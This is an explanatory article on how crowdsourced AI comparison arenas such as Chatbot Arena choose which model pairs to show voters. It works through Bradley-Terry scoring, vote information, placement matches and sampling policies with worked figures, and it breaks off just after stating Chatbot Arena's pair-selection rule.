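# Choosing which models to compare in crowdsourced arenas

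## How a comparison arena works and where the choice of pairs enters

A comparison arena is a website that ranks AI language models by the votes of its visitors. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better answer. The operator uses many votes to compute a score for each model and publishes a ranking. Each visitor sees only a few of the possible match-ups, so the operator has to choose which two models to show. That choice affects how precise the scores are and how long it takes to score a new model.

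LMSYS, a research collective, opened the best-known of these sites as Chatbot Arena in April 2023 and gave it its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The team renamed it LMArena when they turned it into a company in 2025 (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million users a month by its own count.

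### One battle from prompt to score

In a battle, a user types whatever prompt they like, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper on the platform, that they offer no ready-made prompts because they want varied ones.

The site then draws a pair of models, and a copy of FastChat, its open-source software, from about spring 2024 contains the full procedure. When the user sent the first message, the program picked one model at random, with a probability proportional to a weight of 1, 2 or 4 that the operator had set for that model. It then picked an opponent from the remaining models, also by weight. For some models, the operator had listed preferred rivals, which together received roughly half of the draws. A coin flip decided which model's answer went on the left. The program did not use the text of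 the prompt in any of these steps, so only the operator controlled which models were paired.

The two answers appear side by side, and the user can keep talking to the same two models until one seems better. The 2024 software had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within one chat.

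In the last step, the refit, the operator adds the new votes to the record and recomputes all the scores. Arena-Rank, a software package that LMArena released for anyone to inspect, now does this computation.

### Win matrix, count matrix, comparison graph

Suppose a toy arena has four models, A, B, C and D. The true probability that A beats B is the share of battles A would win if the two met a very large number of times. The win matrix is the table of these probabilities for every pair. Each entry is the chance that the model in the row beats the model in the column.

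| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| **B** | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| **C** | 0.24 | 0.36 | – | 0.64 |
| **D** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.36 | – |

The operator never sees this table and can only estimate it. What the operator does know exactly is the count matrix, the table of how many battles each pair has had. Suppose the toy arena has collected 1,000 votes:

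| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 300 | 50 | 0 |
| **B** | 300 | – | 300 | 50 |
| **C** | 50 | 300 | – | 300 |
| **D** | 0 | 50 | 300 | – |

These counts follow from the pair probabilities, which the platform sets to determine how likely each pair of models is to come up in the next battle. In this example, the platform gave each pair of neighbours in the ranking a probability of 0.30, gave A–C and B–D 0.05 each, and never showed A with D.

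The comparison graph shows the same information without the numbers. Its nodes are the models, and a link joins two models that have met in battle. The toy graph has five of the six possible links. The missing link between A and D does little harm, because the operator can estimate how A would do against D from the results of A against B, B against C and C against D. This is not possible between models in separate pieces of a graph. If the operator had shown only A with B and C with D, they could not tell whether A is better than C, even with a million votes.

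### From votes to scores

An arena of 50 models has 1,225 pairs and so 1,225 separate probabilities in its win matrix. A ranking needs one number per model. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, through a logistic curve:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Here s_i and s_j are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so only the gaps carry meaning. (Anyone who implements the model from the paper should watch a sign. Chiang and colleagues write that a recorded 1 stands for a win by the second model, while their formula gives the chance of a win by the first.)

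Leaderboards print the scores on the scale of Elo ratings, the rating system of competitive chess. On that scale the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a lead of 100 points, the leader wins about 64% of the time, since 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562 and 1/1.562 is about 0.64. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion to the chess scale as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it purely cosmetic. A score from the first formula must first be divided by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303).

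The toy win matrix comes from Elo-scale scores of 1200, 1100, 1000 and 900 for models A to D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each 100-point step gives the higher-scored model odds of 1.78 to 1. Multiplying the odds for the three steps from A to D gives 5.62 to 1, which is the 85% win probability in the corner of the table.

An arena can compute scores from votes in two ways. Online Elo updates both models' scores after each battle, in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results, so the order of the votes matters and recent battles count more. The other method fits all the votes at once by finding the set of scores that makes them most probable, so their order has no effect.

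In the second method, the fit maximises a sum over all pairs:

Σ [ w_ij · ln p_ij + (n_ij − w_ij) · ln(1 − p_ij) ]

where p_ij is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, w_ij the number of i's wins over j (a tie adds half a win to each side), and n_ij the entry in the count matrix. This is where the choice of pairs enters the arithmetic. A pair with 300 battles has six times the weight in the sum of a pair with 50, which makes some gaps more certain than others and, where no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the true win matrix, can shift the scores themselves.

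Early figures in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) allow a rough check of how closely real votes follow the formula, though the scores there came from online Elo.

| GPT-4 against | Lead in points | Predicted wins | Actual wins, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 191 | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 119 | 66% | 79% |
| Claude-v1 | 50 | 57% | 52% |

The last row has only 66 battles, too few to tell 52% from 57%. Leaving out ties also pushes a lopsided result further from 50%. The mismatches are therefore weak evidence against the model, but they are a reason to treat a score gap as a prediction about a pair and to check that pair's own battles when there are enough of them.

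### From 4,700 votes to 240,000

The platform changed its rule for choosing pairs within days of opening. In the launch post of 3 May, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) reported about 4,700 votes on nine models, collected between 24 April and 1 May. At first they favoured pairings they believed would be strong, based on the ranking they expected from their own earlier benchmarks. It is unclear from the post whether "strong" meant evenly matched. They later switched to uniform sampling, in which every pair has the same probability, to get better coverage. One model, FastChat-T5-3B, joined towards the end. The number of votes per pair was therefore uneven even though the final rule was uniform, because counts accumulate under every rule the operator has used and a model that joins late starts from zero.

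A week later the arena had 13 models and 13,000 votes. The new models included GPT-4, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The score of Vicuna-13B, which had led the first table, fell from 1169 to 1083. LMSYS attributed the general drop in open-source models' scores to their many losses against the new models. An online score depends in part on which opponents a model has recently faced.

In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, the platform replaced online Elo with a Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the change, explains that chess rating methods suit language models poorly because the operator has the complete record of battles and most models do not improve or decline between battles. The online scores had also varied so much that the team had been averaging them over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes.

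The same update shows how gaps in the comparison record can make ratings hard to interpret. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were rated 1201 and 1152, a difference that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. But that version had left the arena on 27 June, when OpenAI's service switched to the newer one, so it had never been compared with models that joined later. LMSYS could not say whether users preferred the older version, whether the mix of users had changed, or whether the missing match-ups made the comparison unfair. It therefore returned the older version to the arena and paired it directly with the newer one. After 1,000 new votes the older version was still doing well, but LMSYS had not yet settled the question.

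By 21 January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on 50 models. Votes had grown about fiftyfold since the launch post, but the average per possible pair had grown only from about 130 to about 200, because the increase from nine models to 50 had raised the number of possible pairs from 36 to 1,225. By then Chiang and colleagues were sampling pairs non-uniformly, concentrating votes on models of similar strength, where the winner is least certain, to reach stable results with fewer votes.

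### What the operator has to decide

An operator has to decide which pairs of models to show, how often to show each pair, when a model or pair has had enough battles, and how to fit scores to the votes. The choice of scoring method can wait, because anyone with the vote record can refit the scores later. The other three decisions have to be made while votes are being collected, since a battle that was never run can't be run once either model is out of service.

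These decisions are hard because the operator has more than one goal. One is precision. If A and B in the toy arena meet 50 times, A will typically win between 51% and 77% of the battles, which implies a lead of 5 to 213 points. With 300 battles, the range narrows to 60 to 142 points. Battles against other opponents provide indirect evidence, but telling close rivals apart still takes many votes, and in early 2024 Chatbot Arena received only 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

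New models draw on the same pool of votes as established ones, so each battle that includes a new model leaves one fewer for comparing two established models. Zheng and colleagues aimed for a system that could rank a new model after relatively few trials, and developers and users both want to know quickly how a new release ranks. In November 2023 the platform added nine models and collected over 25,000 votes for them.

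Users also matter to the choice of pairs, because they vote without pay and can leave. They come partly to try the best models for free. In 2025 the operator wrote, in LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, that it showed the best and newest models more often because community feedback called for frequent access to them. This makes rankings at the bottom of the table less precise. In the toy arena, battles between C and D are the most useful for telling those two models apart, but they give the user the two weakest answers on offer.

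The operator must also generate two answers for each battle, whether or not the user votes. Chatbot Arena started on donated computing power, and according to FastChat's documentation, limited resources might keep it from serving every model. An operator that keeps an old model in the draw uses computing power on answers that few users want, but preserves links in the comparison graph. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the operator may retire a model when several providers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. The policy also has the operator generally sample public models uniformly, with more battles for new and leading models.

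## Uniform sampling and what it costs

Under uniform sampling in a pool of 50 models, each pair has a 1 in 1,225 chance of appearing in the next battle. The operator can draw from a list of all pairs or, equivalently, pick one model at random and then its opponent at random from the other 49. The 2024 FastChat code uses the second method if the operator gives every model the same weight and lists no preferred rivals.

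Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* applies its roughly uniform sampling rule to individual models rather than pairs. Arena also requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for two public models, so a pair of public models and a pair with an unreleased one can have quite different chances of being chosen.

### Reasons to sample uniformly

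Uniform sampling connects the comparison graph quickly. If an operator runs 1,000 random battles among 200 models, the chance that any model misses out altogether is about 1%, even though those battles reach at most 5% of the 19,900 pairs. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, studied designs in which each pair enters the graph with its own probability. They proved that, in a large pool with a bounded range of scores, all the estimated gaps approach the true ones if the smallest of those probabilities is high enough. For a fixed number of votes, uniform sampling makes the smallest probability as large as it can be. (A connected graph is not quite enough for a fit. A model that has lost every battle has no finite score.)

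Uniform sampling also picks pairs without using earlier votes. A lucky run in a model's first battles does not affect its later opponents, so the operator can use the ordinary formulas for standard errors.

With uniform sampling, the operator also doesn't need to weight the votes. In the 2024 paper on the platform, LMSYS aimed by default for scores that count every pair of models equally. When every pair is equally likely to be sampled, an unweighted fit estimates those scores.

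Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *UNICBE*, argue that even allocation also gives the least biased scores. They assume that each opponent and each prompt adds a fixed error to a model's score, and that these errors cancel over the full set. Under these assumptions, they prove that spreading votes evenly leaves the smallest error. In their test on 20 models, with GPT-4o as the judge, scoring a model against a single opponent shifted its score by about 0.05, and scoring it on a single prompt shifted it by more than 0.25, on a scale where the average score was 1. Arena operators control the opponents but not the prompts, so they can remove only the smaller error.

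Yuan and colleagues also looked for cycles in Chatbot Arena's votes on 129 models. They left out pairs with fewer than 50 battles and found 81 sets of three models in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. This is weak evidence that opponents matter, because a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and chance alone would produce some cycles among models of similar strength.

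Outsiders can use the count matrix to check whether an arena sampled pairs uniformly. If 213,576 votes are spread uniformly at random over 1,225 pairs, the average count is 174, and about 95% of pairs should have between 148 and 200. The check works only for a period when the pool of models did not change, because models added later have fewer votes.

### What one vote is worth

A vote is useful to the extent that its result would have been different if the score gap were different. Suppose model i beats model j with probability p. In the Bradley-Terry fit, one battle adds ln p to the total if i wins and ln(1 − p) if i loses. The slope of that term with respect to the gap s_i − s_j is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. At the true gap the slope averages zero, and its average square is

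p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this average square the Fisher information of the vote. It is highest, at 0.25, when the two models are equal.

| Gap in Elo points | Favourite wins | p(1 − p) | Votes to match one even battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3 |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 8 |
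| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 26 |

The loss is slight for rating gaps up to about 200 points and steep above 400. An operator therefore has little reason to avoid moderately uneven battles, but should be cautious about pairing the best model with the worst.

Information from independent votes adds up, so n battles of one pair carry n · p(1 − p). The standard error of the gap is one over the square root of that number. To convert to Elo points, multiply by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7:

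standard error = 173.7 / √(n · p(1 − p))

These figures assume that every vote picks a winner. Ties that count as half a win make the results less variable, so the true errors are a little smaller.

### How votes on one pair inform the others

The formula above uses only the battles between two models, while a leaderboard fit uses all of them. To combine them, give each pair the weight

w_ij = n_ij · p_ij(1 − p_ij)

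The information matrix has a row and a column for each model. Its entry for two different models is −w_ij, and its diagonal entry for model i is the sum of the weights of all i's pairs. A matrix built this way is called the Laplacian of a weighted graph. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, derive it for their leaderboard, which collects votes inside consumer apps. For the toy arena of four models and 1,000 votes, it looks like this:

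| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 78 | −69 | −9 | 0 |
| **B** | −69 | 147 | −69 | −9 |
| **C** | −9 | −69 | 147 | −69 |
| **D** | 0 | −9 | −69 | 78 |

Every row sums to zero because votes are informative only about the gaps between scores, not their overall level. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, so analysts use the pseudo-inverse L⁺, which amounts to fixing the average score at zero. With many votes, the variance of the estimated gap between i and j is L⁺_ii + L⁺_jj − 2L⁺_ij.

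Han and colleagues explain the same calculation with an electrical network, in which each pair of models is a wire with conductance w_ij. The variance of the estimated gap between two models is the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between those two points. Resistances add along a chain, because estimating the gap between A and C through B means adding two estimated gaps, each with its own error. Conductances add when two separate routes connect the same models, because combining two independent estimates of a gap gives a more precise estimate than either one alone.

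In the toy arena, A and D were never compared directly. The chain A–B–C–D alone would give a standard error of 36 points for the gap between them. Adding the A–C and B–D battles lowers it to 31. A and B had 300 battles, which alone give a standard error of 21 points for their gap, and indirect comparisons lower it only to 20.

Extra battles on any pair never raise the effective resistance between any two models, but a vote used on one pair can't be used on another. A better scoring method can't overcome the limits of a high-resistance graph. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that when every linked pair has been compared many times, the best achievable error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

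When the graph is well connected, there is a useful shortcut. Han and colleagues show, for graphs in which each pair meets at most once, that the effective resistance between two models depends almost entirely on how many battles each has had in total. For evenly matched models, the standard error in Elo points is roughly

347 · √(1/N_i + 1/N_j)

where N_i and N_j are the two models' total battles against all opponents.

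### The arithmetic for 50, 100 and 200 models

LMSYS tested its ranking method by replaying 213,576 votes from a period when the platform had about 50 models. Spread evenly over 1,225 pairs, those votes would come to about 174 per pair. For an evenly matched pair, the direct votes alone would give a standard error of 173.7 / √(174 × 0.25), or about 26 points. The 95% interval would be about ±52 points, so a model that truly wins 57% of its battles against a rival (a 50-point lead) could easily appear level with it.

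Battles in the rest of the graph make the estimate much more precise. Each of the 50 models would have about 8,500 battles in total, and the shortcut gives a standard error of 5.3 points. In the table, the number of votes stays fixed as the pool grows, and all models are equally strong.

| Models | Pairs | Votes per pair | Standard error, direct votes only | Standard error, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
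| 50 | 1,225 | 174 | 26 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 43 | 53 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 11 | 106 | 10.6 |

Doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which doubles the error from direct votes. The error from all votes rises by only about 40%, because each model has half as many battles. To keep the direct error at 26 points with 200 models, the operator would need about 3.5 million votes. Keeping the overall error at 5.3 points would take about 870,000, which is still more than a year of voting at 2,000 votes a day.

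Simulations show the same pattern. LMSYS found that its confidence intervals widened as it added models but still covered the true scores about as often as they should. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) drew pairs uniformly and found that the total squared error grew with the square of the number of items and was inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. It used the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

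Indirect comparisons can make up for a shortage of direct votes only if the Bradley-Terry model is approximately right. Measuring how often A beats B without relying on the model requires direct votes between the two. The standard error of that win rate is about 4 percentage points with 174 votes and about 15 with 11, which makes an estimate from 11 votes close to useless.

Real pools have grown well past 50 models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models and 2 million battles on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. An even spread over all 29,403 pairs would give about 68 battles per pair, though many pairs could never have been compared because models were added and removed during that time.

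### Where uniform sampling is good enough

If the models are close in strength, an operator gains little by abandoning uniform sampling. Shah and colleagues compared designs that fix the pairs before any votes come in. They proved that an even spread over all pairs gives the lowest possible total squared error, up to a constant factor, and that a chain in which each model meets only its neighbours does worse. With 50 equally strong models and 213,576 votes, a chain estimates the rating gap between neighbours with a standard error of 5.3 points, the same as under uniform sampling, but the standard error for the gap between the two end models is 37 points.

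Under uniform sampling, the average vote carries less information as the scores spread out. If scores are evenly spaced over 200 points, the average vote carries 95% of the information of an even battle. Over 400 points it carries 84%, and over 1,000 points only 53%. In the 1,000-point pool, 36% of battles pair models more than 400 points apart, and these battles supply about a tenth of the information.

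Uniform sampling is most wasteful at the two ends of the table, where a model has close rivals on only one side. In a pool of 100 models spread over 1,000 points, the average vote involving the top model gives about a third as much information as a vote between two equal models. With 213,576 votes, the gap between the top two models has a standard error of about 13 points, compared with 9.5 for two neighbours in the middle. This is a drawback for a leaderboard, since most readers care about the top. Wang and colleagues simulated pools with the same spread and found that restricting battles to fairly close models cut the total variance of the scores by 32% to 37%.

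The waste matters less when the pool is small and has plenty of votes. In May 2023, LMSYS had 13,000 votes on 13 models, an average of 167 for each of the 78 pairs. Spread evenly, those votes would have given close models a standard error of about 11 points, which was good enough for a first table where many of the gaps were far larger. Wang and colleagues also began with random sampling, for roughly two weeks and with about ten models. They had no scores yet, so they could not have known which models were close.

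Uniform sampling is hard to defend as the only rule for a large pool with a wide spread, and new releases make it harder to defend. A model that joins 50 others appears in 2 of every 51 battles. At 1,500 votes a day, that is about 59 battles a day, and after a week its score still has a standard error of at least 17 points. If it joins 200 others, it gets about 15 battles a day, and the standard error after a week is at least 34 points.

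## Giving new and leading models more battles

At 1,500 votes a day under uniform sampling, a model that joins 50 others needs 17 days to reach 1,000 battles, and one that joins 200 others needs about 67. New models arrive faster than that. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026, five of them on one day. To score a new model while people still care about the result, an operator has to give it more than an equal share of battles.

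### What 1,000 battles buy

Suppose a new model plays 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents whose scores the operator already knows. The standard error of its score is 173.7 / √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 11 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±22 points. If the opponents are all 400 points stronger or weaker, each battle provides a third as much information, so the standard error rises to about 19 points and the interval widens to ±37 points.

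Real opponents' scores also contain errors, but these matter little for models that have had many battles. If each opponent has had 8,500 battles, the first figure rises from 11.0 points to at most 11.6.

The statistical case for giving new models extra battles is that those battles reduce a new model's error far more than losing them increases an established model's error. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 battles cuts a new model's error from 11 to 7.8 points. Taking 1,000 battles from an established model that has 8,500 raises its error from 3.8 to 4.0 points.

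If a model's chance of being drawn depends on its weight, as in the 2024 FastChat code, a model joining 200 others of weight 1 needs a weight of about 10 to collect 1,000 battles in a week. It would then appear in 9% of all battles. If five such models joined together, at least one of them would appear in 36% of battles.

An operator can also collect more votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly sampled models, and on 12 May it began counting those votes on the leaderboards. Arena expected the extra votes to settle ranks faster. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

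### Arena's sampling policy

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 has three rules that affect how many battles a model gets:

- Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models.
- A public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", but Arena may adjust it for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. Its example is showing new or leading public models more often.
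- Arena lists a public model after its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

The first rule lets unreleased models appear in up to 80% of battles and so supply up to 40% of the answers that users compare. At 1,500 votes a day, the rule guarantees only 300 direct comparisons between public models. The other battles could help compare two public models only indirectly, when both have faced the same unreleased model.

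The policy includes no test for whether a rating is stable. As the figures above show, 1,000 votes can leave an interval of ±22 points even with ideal opponents. That is precise enough to place a model in the right part of the table, but not to separate it from close rivals. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes against equal opponents.

Votes from before a model's release can count towards its first listing, but Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Arena does not say how many votes that requires. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, so a developer cannot end it during a lucky run. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models before the test is complete.

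The rules have changed several times. LMSYS (2024) also waited for a stable rating before listing a model, but set no minimum number of votes. By September 2025 the minimum was 1,000. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of that month, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. The April 2026 version replaced this with the mostly uniform rule. A later, undated version from Arena keeps the 1,000-vote minimum and the 20% rule, and extends the sampling policy to agent mode. It still allows adjustments, but no longer gives new and leading models as examples.

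Under the 2025 rule, a new model's extra traffic faded as votes narrowed its confidence interval, so nobody had to decide when the model had stopped being new. The 2026 wording leaves that decision to the operator. None of the three versions gives a formula, so a reader can't work out a model's expected traffic from the policy alone. In all three, Arena also claims that reweighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased whatever the probabilities are, though LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that reweighting widens the intervals.

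### Measuring models and pleasing users

LMArena's *two year celebration* (2025) gives two aims for showing some models more often: to serve users the best models and to settle the scores of new ones quickly. The second aim is mainly statistical, although users also like to be among the first to try a new release.

There is also a statistical case for giving leading models more battles, because uniform sampling is inefficient at the top of the leaderboard. But the extra battles help much more if they are against other leading models.

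Giving all the leading models a higher weight partly achieves this, because the weights multiply when two of them are paired. Suppose a pool of 200 models has ten leaders, and the operator gives each leader a weight of 4 and every other model a weight of 1. At 1,500 votes a day, battles between two leaders rise from about 3 to 42 a day. The share of battles with at least one leader rises from 10% to 32%, so users also see good models more often.

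The two aims conflict when a leading model already has a precise score. Users still want to try it, but another 1,000 votes would barely reduce the error in its score. They also conflict when a new model turns out to be weak, because the battles that measure it best give users two poor answers. If an operator published separate weights for the two aims, outsiders could see how much traffic each one takes. This also matters for fairness, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputes how evenly Chatbot Arena treated providers.

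### Placement matches

Extra traffic does the most good when the opponents are close in strength, but at first the operator doesn't know how strong a new model is. Wang and colleagues deal with this on Inclusion Arena through placement matches, a short series of battles that gives the model a rough starting score. The method is a binary search through the existing ranking:

1. The operator chooses a range of ranks in which to search. This can be the whole table or a narrower range based on what is known about the model.
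2. The new model plays T battles against the median model in that range.
3. If the new model wins more often than it loses, the operator keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise the operator keeps the lower half. The median model stays in the range as an endpoint.
4. The operator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the new model's win rate against a median model is close to 50%, or fewer than three models remain in the range.
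5. The operator calculates the new model's score from the last opponent's score and the win rate against it.

Suppose 15 models have scores from 1400 down to 700, spaced 50 points apart, and a new model's true score is 1275. With T = 50, it first meets the model ranked eighth, which has a score of 1050, and wins 39 of the 50 battles. The range narrows to ranks 1 to 8. It then meets the model ranked fourth, at 1250, and wins 27 battles, or 54%. If the operator treats this as close to even, the search ends after 100 battles with a score of

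1250 + 400 · log₁₀(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 1278

The result depends more on chance than it appears to, because a score based on the last 50 battles has a standard error of about 49 points. Wang and colleagues used T = 10 in a simulation on Chatbot Arena data, which gives a standard error of 110 points. Such a starting score is accurate enough to find suitable opponents but not to publish a rank.

The search needs few battles even in a large pool. With 50 models, it takes at most six rounds, or 300 battles at T = 50. Narrowing the starting range to eight models cuts this to at most three rounds, but the search can't find the model's true place if it lies outside that range.

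A new model never meets the top-ranked model during placement, because each round needs at least three models in the range and the new model plays the median one. If the new model is the best in the pool, its last opponent is usually the second-ranked model, and it has to meet the top-ranked model afterwards.

A model that wins all of its last T battles has no finite score under the formula in step 5. Fitting scores to all the votes similarly requires a chain of wins and a chain of losses linking each model to every other. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on an arena for computer-using agents, attributes this condition to Ford. Binary search helps to meet it, because a model that keeps winning moves on to stronger opponents.

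There is little direct evidence of how much placement matches help. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, new models went through placement no matter how opponents were chosen for existing models, so the results don't isolate the effect of placement. On the live platform, some recently added models had less stable scores than they would have had under uniform sampling with the same total number of battles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those models' low battle counts. Placement matches help find a model's approximate position, but the model still needs many more votes for a precise score.

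### When the search goes the wrong way

Each round of placement depends on a small sample. Suppose a new model would beat the median model 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points. In 50 battles, it wins fewer than 25 about 20% of the time and exactly 25 about 9% of the time. If a coin flip settles the 25–25 splits, the search moves in the wrong direction about 24% of the time.

| True win rate | Lead in points | Wrong turn, T = 10 | Wrong turn, T = 50 | Wrong turn, T = 200 |
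|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 60% | 70 | 27% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 147 | 10% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

Most wrong turns happen in close matches, where they do limited harm. The new model is sent to the half below the median model, beats most of the opponents there and finishes just below the median, about 35 points too low. A wrong turn against an opponent 147 points weaker is more serious, and with T = 10 it happens in one out of ten such matches.

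The rule about stopping near 50% prevents many of these errors. Wang and colleagues don't say how close the win rate has to be. If the operator treats 23 to 27 wins out of 50 as even and a model's true win rate is 55%, the search goes in the wrong direction only 8% of the time, stops at about the right place 42% of the time, and continues in the right direction 50% of the time.

The operator could also let the number of battles vary. In *Active Ranking of Experts Based on their Performances in Many Tasks* (2023), each comparison in a binary search runs until its chance of error is below a set limit, and the limits add up to the total error allowed. For six rounds and a total of 5%, each round may have an error of about 0.8%. With the number of battles fixed in advance, meeting that limit takes about 30 battles if the true win rate is 70% and about 570 if it is 55%. Such limits would use the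 most votes on the least important decisions, since a model that is nearly even with its opponent is already close to its correct rank.

A better remedy is to refit the new model's score after every round, using all of its placement votes, and choose the next opponent from the new score. In the example with 15 models, using the votes from both rounds reduces the standard error from 49 to 38 points. The operator can then correct an early mistake, because no part of the table is permanently excluded.

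*RAVEN-Eval* (2026), which ranks video-generation models, avoids the search. It starts with four rounds in which every model gets some comparisons, then uses TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps a score and an uncertainty for each model. The scheduler favours pairs with uncertain ratings, gives a bonus to models with few comparisons and discourages showing the same model twice in a row.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses more comparisons because it pairs a new model with every existing one, on prompts chosen to make the two answers differ as much as possible. At ten prompts per opponent, adding a model to a pool of 50 would take 500 comparisons. An arena can't copy this method directly because its users write the prompts.

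### Choosing opponents for one model

After placement, the operator has to choose the opponents that will make the new model's score most precise. Evenly matched battles carry the most information, but the precision of the opponent's own score also matters. Suppose a new model plays 1,000 battles against a single opponent of equal strength that has had only 200 other battles. The new model's score then has a standard error of about 27 points, most of it from uncertainty in the opponent's score. With an opponent 100 points away that has had 8,500 battles, the standard error is about 12 points. Using several well-measured opponents is safer still, because their errors partly cancel.

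Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested a method for choosing battles that narrow the confidence interval of one target model. They estimate the variance of the target's score as

1 / Σ n_mj · p_mj(1 − p_mj)

where m is the target and the sum covers all of its opponents j. For each possible new battle, they calculate an influence score, an estimate of how much that battle would change this quantity, without refitting the whole leaderboard. The formula ignores errors in the opponents' scores, so it can't favour a well-measured opponent over a poorly measured one.

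They compared this method with two others. The first was Chatbot Arena's pair-selection rule, restricted to battles with the target. This rule picks the opponent whose next battle should most reduce the uncertainty of that pair. The second drew pairs at random from the whole pool. For each dataset, they chose one target near the top, one in the middle and one lower down, and added 12 battles per target with each method.

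Their data came from seven sources: 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 49,938 AI judgements of chatbot answers, 3,355 expert votes from the MT-Bench test, 29,849 votes on vision models, 10,501 votes on web-development models, and results from basketball and tennis.

On average, the influence-based method narrowed the target's interval by 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for Chatbot Arena's rule and 0.02% for random pairs. But on one dataset, Chatbot Arena's rule appears to have done better, with 0.39% against 0.28%. The results also varied a lot between targets, often by more than the difference between the two methods.

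The reductions are tiny because the targets already had far more than 12 battles. In the main Chatbot Arena dataset, the average model had about 1,800 battles, and 12 more of average informativeness would narrow its interval by about 0.33%. The average advantage over Chatbot Arena's rule is equivalent to about two extra votes in 12. Random pairs did poorly mostly because few of them included the target, so their result doesn't show how well randomly chosen opponents for the target would have done.

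Oyarhoseini and colleagues also simulated the outcomes, always giving the win to the model with the higher current score, whereas real votes include upsets. And they tested models that already had a record, not new ones. Twelve more battles would narrow the interval of a model with only 100 battles by more than 5%, but its score would also be so uncertain that the operator could easily misjudge which opponents were close.

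## Picking the pairs that reduce uncertainty most

An operator can choose informative battles for the whole leaderboard, not only for one new model. Before each battle, the platform estimates how much a vote on each pair would reduce uncertainty and gives more useful pairs a higher chance of being picked. The uncertainty can be large. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model could have held any rank from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

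The rules for picking pairs differ mainly in whether they target uncertainty about the result of the next vote, one pair's win rate, or the scores of all the models. The choice of target changes which battles are run.

### Chatbot Arena's rule

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS gives a rule that sets each pair probability in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval:

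P(a) ∝ √(V_a / n_a) − √(V_a / (n_a + 1))

Here a is a pair of models, n_a is its entry in the count matrix, and V_a is an estimate of its variance. (Whether the live site ever used the rule is a separate question.)

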